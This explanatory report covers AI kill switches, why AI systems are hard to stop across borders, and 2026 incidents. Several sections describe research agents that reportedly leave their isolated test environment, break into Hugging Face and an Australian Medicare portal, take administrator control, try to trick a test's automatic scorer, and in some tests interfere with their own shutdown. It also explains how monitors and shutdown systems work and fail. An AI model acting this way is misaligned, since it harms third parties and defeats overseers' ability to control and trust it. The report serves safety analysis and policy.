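# AI systems without a reliable kill switch: cross-border harm and who is responsible

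## What is an AI kill switch, and what would make one reliable?

An AI kill switch is any technical means of quickly halting an AI system or cutting off what it can do, together with the authority to use it. The term covers acts as different as unplugging a server, closing a customer's account and cancelling the passwords that an AI program uses. It became common in politics in 2026, when US legislators proposed requiring kill switches for the most capable models.

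The company that trained an AI system, the customer who uses it, the computers it runs on and the people it affects are often spread across several countries. If nobody can reliably stop the system, a failure that begins in one country can injure people in another, and it is unclear who should have acted and who should pay. Nobody can say who failed to stop a system until it is clear what stopping it would take.

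### From the factory floor to software

The idea of a kill switch comes from industrial safety. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. Factories have two familiar kinds. One is the red emergency button, which a person presses. The other is the safety instrumented system of a refinery or chemical plant, which uses sensors, control logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state automatically when a reading crosses a set threshold.

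Both work on equipment that stays in one place. "In a factory, it's one big switch," says Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). He calls the switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

Large AI services run across many data centres, with backup systems that save the work when one site fails (The Indian Express, 2026). Those backups may also keep a service running through a shutdown that misses some of its sites. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can pull out a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible.

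### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can use the model by loading them onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and sending it requests. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and cannot switch off other people's copies.

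An AI model on its own only produces output. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes the model as the engine of an AI system, which adds other components such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

The step from output to action is the important one for stopping an agent. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) uses email as an example in *The Law of Stop*. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. That program is ordinary software, so an operator can stop it by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

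The program that runs an AI agent is very easy to move. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen says the program is only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch from one company's model to another's if the connection drops. So if a developer shuts off its own model, the agent may carry on with a competitor's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong for an agent whose program runs on one known computer, but fair for one that has spread to unknown computers.

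Four parties normally have a hand in all this, and each holds a different switch:

- The developer builds the model. If it also hosts the model, it can stop answering requests, from one customer or from all of them.
- The deployer puts the model to use, for instance by giving an agent access to its accounts. It can shut down the agent's program and take away its tools.
- The infrastructure operator owns the computers or the network. It can turn off machines and connections, often without knowing what runs on them.
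- The user gives the agent its tasks, and can end a session or withdraw permissions, which stops only the work done for that user.

### The levels at which a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort interventions by level, from the physical equipment to the software and connections through which a system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown there. That party is not necessarily the AI's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad.

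The lowest level is the hardware, where an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the possible controls, along with interconnect limits, which restrict the links that let many chips work together as one machine. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every chip should need a keep-alive signal from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. Perez observes that such proposals reverse the default, since the system stops unless somebody renews its permission. They still leave open who decides on renewal and on what evidence. Cutting the power can also destroy the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

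A kill switch can also act one level up, on the servers. An agent's program and the model behind it usually run on machines that belong to different firms, so there are two things to turn off. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, the model stays available to everyone else, and someone can start the program again elsewhere. If the developer stops the model, the program and any instructions it has already sent keep running.

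Network measures range from blocking a single internet address to severing the links between many. Their advantage over the other measures is that the target of an attack can block incoming traffic without the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. This protects the target but doesn't stop the agent.

Another way to stop an AI system is to cut off access. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its model. A deployer can revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to enter other services. Security practitioners quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving every agent its own identity, with permissions only for its task, and sending its requests through a gateway where staff can watch for odd behaviour. Access controls are the most precise stops available, but they are incomplete because an agent that loses one tool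 may retry or find another way to reach the same goal.

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model, whom the provider can simply block, with an agent that has escaped its test environment without its deployer noticing. Stopping the escaped agent may require several broad measures at once, and coordination among those who control them. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

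Some people would drop the word "switch". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the metaphor is reductive. They are right about the engineering, but the term is still useful as long as nobody takes it to mean a single device.

### Perez's four questions and four cases

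A list of levels shows where a system could be stopped, but not whether anyone will stop it or whether they should. Perez argues that stopping is as much an institutional practice as a technical one. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He then compares three old technologies with AI agents.

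| Case | What a stop can do | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Halt the whole machine at once, in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | Bring the process down in stages; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators; regulators and courts by order | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
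| Railway | Halt trains through cords, brakes and signals that staff must coordinate | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers assess alarms and can start a stop themselves | Triggers for each role, written in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Halt one part at a time; effects elsewhere remain | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part; nobody for the whole | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the system may corrupt | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

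Even an escalator's stop button works only if someone presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

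Stopping a process plant can itself be dangerous. The running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so the law leaves shutdown to qualified people who follow a set sequence. They can still misread the signs. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, staff attributed control-room alarms to a familiar fault, and a toxic release killed four workers.

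When a train stops, it changes what is safe for the trains around it, so a passenger alarm pulled between stations on a modern British train alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes. This arrangement is sensible, but it went wrong at Holland Park station in London in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

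AI agents combine these difficulties and add another, because a capable system may resist its own shutdown. Perez mentions only in passing that the older cases had the advantage of each involving a concrete technology within a single domain. An escalator, for example, has an owner and an address, whereas an AI agent may depend on several firms under several governments.

### Five conditions of a reliable stop

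Judging by how these stops fail, a reliable one must find the system, reach every running part of it, work in time, keep the system stopped, and do less harm than it prevents.

Someone has to find an AI system before they can shut it down, and detecting the harm it causes is not enough to locate it. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face halted an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could defend itself but could not have told anyone which machines to turn off.

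It is hard for a kill switch to reach every part of an AI agent's work because the work spreads to other systems. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check whether it is still pending. Any changes the agent made to records also remain after it is halted.

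How quickly a kill switch must work depends on the harm. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has an automated monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is quick for an institution, but too slow for one of Perez's scenarios, in which an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. OpenAI says it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would make its system more like the refinery's safety system than the red button.

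A reliable kill switch also has to keep the system stopped. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train overnight above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without setting enough hand brakes to hold it. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine to supply air, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. An AI agent can similarly resume after a stop if someone, or the agent itself, restarts it on another computer. The agent must therefore be unable to alter the controls that keep it stopped, and someone has to check that those controls are still in force.

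A reliable kill switch must do less harm than it prevents, which rules out many stops that would otherwise work. Turning off a data centre to halt one agent also turns off every other customer's systems there. Attackers can also exploit a stop that is too easy to trigger. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

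Authority is not one of the five conditions because it is already part of the definition, so a cable that nobody is allowed to pull is not a kill switch. Whether a stop is reliable also depends on the incident. Pulling one cable can meet all five conditions when the only copy of a system runs in the next room, but fail most of them a week later when copies are running in places nobody has identified.

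### One failure, four countries

When an attempt to stop an AI system fails and people are harmed as a result, someone may be held responsible in three ways. Liability is a legal duty, usually of a company or a person, to compensate for harm. State responsibility arises under international law when a state breaches an obligation it owes to others. A company can be liable even if no state has done anything wrong. Political accountability means that ministers, officials or executives must explain themselves and may lose their posts, whether or not anyone broke a law.

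In a hypothetical case, a company in country A builds an agent that maintains computer networks, and hosts the model behind it. A customer in country B runs the agent's program on rented computers in country C. The agent goes beyond its task and disables the systems of several hospitals in country D that have no contract with any of these firms. Doctors lose access to patient records and have to turn ambulances away.

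The company in A can stop the model from answering. The customer in B can revoke the agent's credentials, and the data centre in C can turn off the machines. The hospitals can disconnect their networks, which may protect them from further damage but does not restore the records. The government of D has the strongest reason to order the agent stopped, but every switch that would halt it is in another country.

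## Why are AI systems hard to stop?

In the hospital case, the people with off switches may not know that anything is wrong. Situations like this can arise when the source is unknown, copies run in several places, the weights are outside the developer's control, or instructions already sent keep executing. Another obstacle is that usually no single party controls every part. These obstacles can exist even when the AI system is not working against its operators. Perez reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, but nobody knows how often that happens in real use.

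### An unknown source

Technicians at the hospitals in country D would see files disappearing and connections arriving from a data centre in C, and might well take this for an ordinary criminal attack. The owner of the data centre would know which customer rents the machines, but probably not what the customer runs on them. The developer in A would see one account among many. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026 until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

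Reliably stopping an AI system first requires finding it, and the search takes time. The firms that build and run agents have to make most of the fixes, because they hold the records. If every agent carried an identifier that outsiders could read, and every developer kept logs it could search by target, developers could trace a hospital's complaint to the right account much faster.

Developers can also monitor their systems for trouble before a victim complains. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since studied that attack in detail, and it would be harder to make the same claim about a future attack.

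### Copies in several places

Suppose the developer in A traces the agent and the data centre in C turns off the machines. The shutdown is still incomplete if a second copy of the agent's program is running with another hosting company, and it won't last if someone restarts the program from that copy.

Finding copies of an agent one by one is slow, so it makes more sense to cut off something they all depend on. Each copy needs a model to answer its requests, so if they all use the same hosted model, its developer can disable them together by refusing those requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August 2026. According to Gulf News's summary, stopping the agents' own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the infrastructure running their models.

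This remedy can fail because an agent's program can switch to a competitor's model. Preventing that would take coordination among model providers, which The Indian Express lists among the reasons a kill switch at the model level is hard to build. Groups of agents also need a channel for exchanging messages, and operators may have to cut that too. Perez left such channels off his list of places to interrupt an agent, and notes that the July incident revealed the omission.

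### Published or stolen weights

A developer can stop a model by refusing requests only while the developer controls it. Copies run from published or stolen weights don't connect to the developer's systems, so the developer cannot shut them down, and often nobody can find them.

Ordering people to delete their copies of a model is a weak remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the models it had built from users' biometric data without proper consent. Perez points out that the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion, because weights can be copied quickly and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise. Everalbum was also one identified company under one regulator, whereas a published model may have holders in dozens of countries, with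 no list of who they are.

The dependable safeguards come before a model's weights spread, when its developer decides whether to publish them and how well to guard them if it doesn't. After that, hardware is the main thing left to control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license". Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. Changing chip designs could take years, according to The Indian Express, and the scheme would still miss chips already in use and models small enough to run without the newest ones.

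### Instructions already sent

Turning off every machine in C would not restore the hospitals' records or withdraw commands that other systems have already accepted. Perez gives a more serious hypothetical, in which an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. Someone halts the agent, but the plants take days to recover and the population has no other supply. In such cases, the agent may stop as intended, but its effects in other systems continue and the stop comes too late to prevent the harm.

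Perez proposes slowing down actions that nobody can undo. The law could require a bank to hold an agent's transfers for a time before settling them, or a storage service to keep deleted files recoverable, so that a person can step in. He would limit such delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records, which no agent can alter, and to practise restoring them. Good offline copies might help the hospitals in D more than any kill switch would.

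Earlier warning would also help. Agents often go wrong through a series of small steps that each look reasonable on their own. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Whether four steps is enough depends on how fast the agent works and whether the warning triggers an automatic response.

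The original problem may also continue when staff turn a stopped system back on, so Gulf News recommends that they first check for unfinished transactions and scheduled work.

### Divided control

Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. The model provider typically controls only the model and its servers. Even at a single place, different parties may hold the permissions needed to keep the agent stopped. A stop that needs several parties may therefore be incomplete, or be delayed until the slowest party responds.

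In Perez's account, whoever has the legal authority to order a stop may lack the technical means, and whoever is best placed to see the danger may have neither. These parties also have different interests, and the one that profits from the system has little incentive to interrupt it. In the hospital case, that is the customer in B, who could revoke the agent's credentials in a minute but would lose a day's maintenance work.

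Voluntary cooperation can help somewhat. After Conficker, a self-spreading malicious program, appeared in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant whom Perez quotes said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

Perez would therefore legally require each party to keep its own switch working and to use it when ordered. An interruption plan would also bind everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the agent, before the agent goes into use. Each party would need a way to check that an order is genuine, because an impostor has more people to impersonate when more people can order a stop.

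### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to find out how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He used the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

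Neither model had access to the other's answers. For each incident, each model read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a procedure he had set in advance, which included judging some cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

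In 972 of these cases (80%), nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez records no stop in this case, although the mall docked its robots within days.

Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it began producing racist output. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases. The remaining 32 were built-in technical stops, the closest thing to what most people mean by a kill switch.

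Perez then looked at why the other 972 systems kept running. In 340 cases, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but not available. For 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to perform or compel the stop. The other 126 lacked the technology. He concludes that for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one.

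For agents the result is the other way round, as the breakdown by autonomy shows.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Stop possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 538 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 59 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 20% | 632 | 506 | 126 |

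Of the 35 agentic cases in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology to stop the system and 5 lacked the authority. A new law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would have done little in those 30 cases, because nobody had a working switch.

This is weak evidence for the hospital case, though, because Perez counts as agentic anything that pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision. The 30 cases therefore include 15 vehicles and 8 robots, and only 6 involve software agents. His counts also imply that failing to use a switch was a more common problem with agents than not having one, though he doesn't dwell on this. Nobody stopped the system in 82 of the 120 agentic incidents. In 35 of those there was no stop, and in the other 47 a stop was available but nobody used it.

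The study has other limits, most of which Perez states himself. The database contains only reported incidents, and a system stopped before it causes harm is unlikely to make the news, so the study's 80% figure is not the rate for AI failures in general. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on feasibility. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed his coding in 5, so both models can make the same mistake.

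The figure of 506 is less certain than the figure of 972, partly because there is no measure of how far the models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing. Perez's rules also automatically classified a large group of harms, deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms, as legal problems. Claude cited that rule as a reason in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main problem with deepfakes is that no software can reliably screen them out would classify many of these cases as technical.

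Perez did not plan the breakdown by autonomy before he saw the data, and the autonomy labels were among the least reliable. The finding that people seldom stop harmful systems is better supported. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop.

### The case for ordinary means

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the problem is overstated. Frontier models with private weights run on specialised chips in data centres that somebody owns and can locate. The programs that turn their output into action are conventional software, and, as Perez says, conventional measures will stop them. On this view, the obstacles arise mainly when people give an agent too much network access, fail to keep logs or publish the weights, and a firm that does none of these things would be able to locate its system and turn it off.

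There is good evidence that AI systems can often be stopped. Anthropic withdrew two models from every user in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them, which shows that a developer can stop serving a hosted model everywhere. Perez classified none of the 1,213 incidents in his study as impossible to stop even in principle. In 47 agentic cases, a way to stop the system existed but was not used, which suggests that training and clear responsibility might achieve more than new inventions.

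The argument is sound for a system confined to known machines, but operators can be wrong about whether a system is confined. OpenAI meant the agents in its July test to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, and they did not. The ordinary means of stopping an agent also have no effect on instructions it has already sent. Nor can they stop a model whose weights are already on other people's computers, however well its developer behaves from then on.

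### What developers have built

OpenAI's newest shutdown system relies on just this kind of confinement. The company announced Control Room on 9 November 2026 and says that it already covers its research infrastructure, where staff train and test models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) both describe how it works:

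1. A researcher's job, such as a training experiment or a test, registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. The number ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job attaches this number to every request it makes for output from a model.
3. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
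4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped, and the model's software refuses the job's further requests.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of traffic. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, model output stops, much as a refinery's safety system may shut the plant down when it loses power.

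Each job has a number, which makes the system easy to find. Although Control Room is called a "kill switch", it stops only the model's output. The job's own code keeps running, so operators may still have to deal with what that code is doing. They would also need to keep it from registering again as a new job. The announcement covers only research systems. OpenAI says it already has quick shutdown tools and a more centralised set-up for the systems that serve customers, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

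The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours. Control Room would shorten only the part of such a delay that comes after the decision to stop. The link to automated monitoring could shorten the rest, and it moves OpenAI towards the fully autonomous shutdown it said in September it wanted for severe cases. Where an alert goes to staff instead, OpenAI's rule allows them 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, which is much longer than the 35 seconds.

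Other companies sell switches to deployers. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The Indian Express names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the firms that have developed kill switches.

Any central switch is also a target for attackers. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant, written to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Someone who took over a system like Control Room could turn off work that should continue, or keep a dangerous job running while the screen showed it as stopped.

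Most of these claims, including the 35 seconds, come from the companies themselves, but outsiders have tested some of the monitoring that a stop depends on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to Axios, Anthropic also ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in all ten.

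Neither exercise measured how quickly or completely anyone could shut a system down. Gulf News calls for outside tests of the whole response, from detecting a problem to restoring services without new damage. Such tests would matter more if developers had promised to keep shutdown tools, but Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no provision for halting a running model.

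## What have the incidents of 2026 shown?

In 2026, agents from several large developers broke into other organisations' computers. Two of these incidents are publicly documented in detail. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not know until OpenAI sent an email 83 days later. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which noticed within days but did not know whom to call.

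### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

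The agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process datasets for the platform, and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines. They took credentials for other services and copied four private code repositories. They also took over someone else's application on the cloud platform Modal.

Hugging Face's customers seem to have suffered little harm. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a statement that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform.

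It is unclear whether the attack crossed a border. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) calls Hugging Face a US technology firm, which would make both companies American. OpenAI's report says the agents took credentials from machines in four cloud regions, the areas into which cloud companies group their data centres, but it names no country, and the regions could be in one country or several.

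Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses AI to separate threats from routine activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, though they still could not tell whose model had carried it out.

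Hugging Face later estimated that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, in a reconstruction that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The last of some 17,600 recovered actions dates from 13 July. Hugging Face may not have been solely responsible for ending the attack, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish.

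OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to notice odd activity in the company's research systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Neither company connected these findings until they shared them. OpenAI publicly named itself on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

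Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its own systems, but this did not stop agents elsewhere. On 19 July, agents still running inside OpenAI gained administrator control over part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the tests after investigating the alert. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. They then found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Finding and stopping everything took nine days, even though OpenAI controlled both the models and the records.

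### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites several warning signs from the company's own report. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents taking the ExploitGym test and probing the research network. The staff on call said there was no need to stop the run.

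By 4 July, the agents had overloaded a shared internal service. OpenAI took it offline the next day and discovered that the agents had gained administrator control over it. Staff made repairs and blocked some of the agents' routes, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI says the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

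OpenAI also invited researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

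The investigation was only partly independent. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from data the company supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They also admit that, while drafting, they had in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

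Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, it did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the quality of OpenAI's response. The account of how OpenAI missed, traced and halted its agents therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. Much of that account is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

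### The Australian Medicare portal

The breach in Australia began when OpenAI gave an internal agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what followed through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

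The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 to 5am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything.

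In this case, an American company's agent did access systems in another country. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, calls it one of the highest-profile cases of AI agents accessing systems outside the US.

Nobody noticed the breach or stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia 29 days later, at 2.42am on 10 September, when its security team emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. That was 83 days after the breach. Counts of 84 days combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

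There were also delays on the Australian side. Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

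It seems that victims can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and some of the messages are about publicity. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to guard against further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

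Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

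Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks by then. Altman may not have known, but the company had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox.

### Australia's response

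On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. One recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Albanese went further and said companies would have to report them.

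He also announced a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The rules will be part of a bill the government plans to introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Ministers are considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which makes sense when the victim may have no other way to find out.

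None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's position over the June breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Whether the agent broke the law is uncertain, however, since the government was still considering in October whether the breach had been illegal.

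### Other breaches, and how common they are

OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident involving a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked the site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, though the employees' complaint was about executives.

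The "wiki incident" involved a German wiki, which suggests that harm crossed a border but does not prove it, because the site's servers and owners could be anywhere. OpenAI said in its statement on the incident that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

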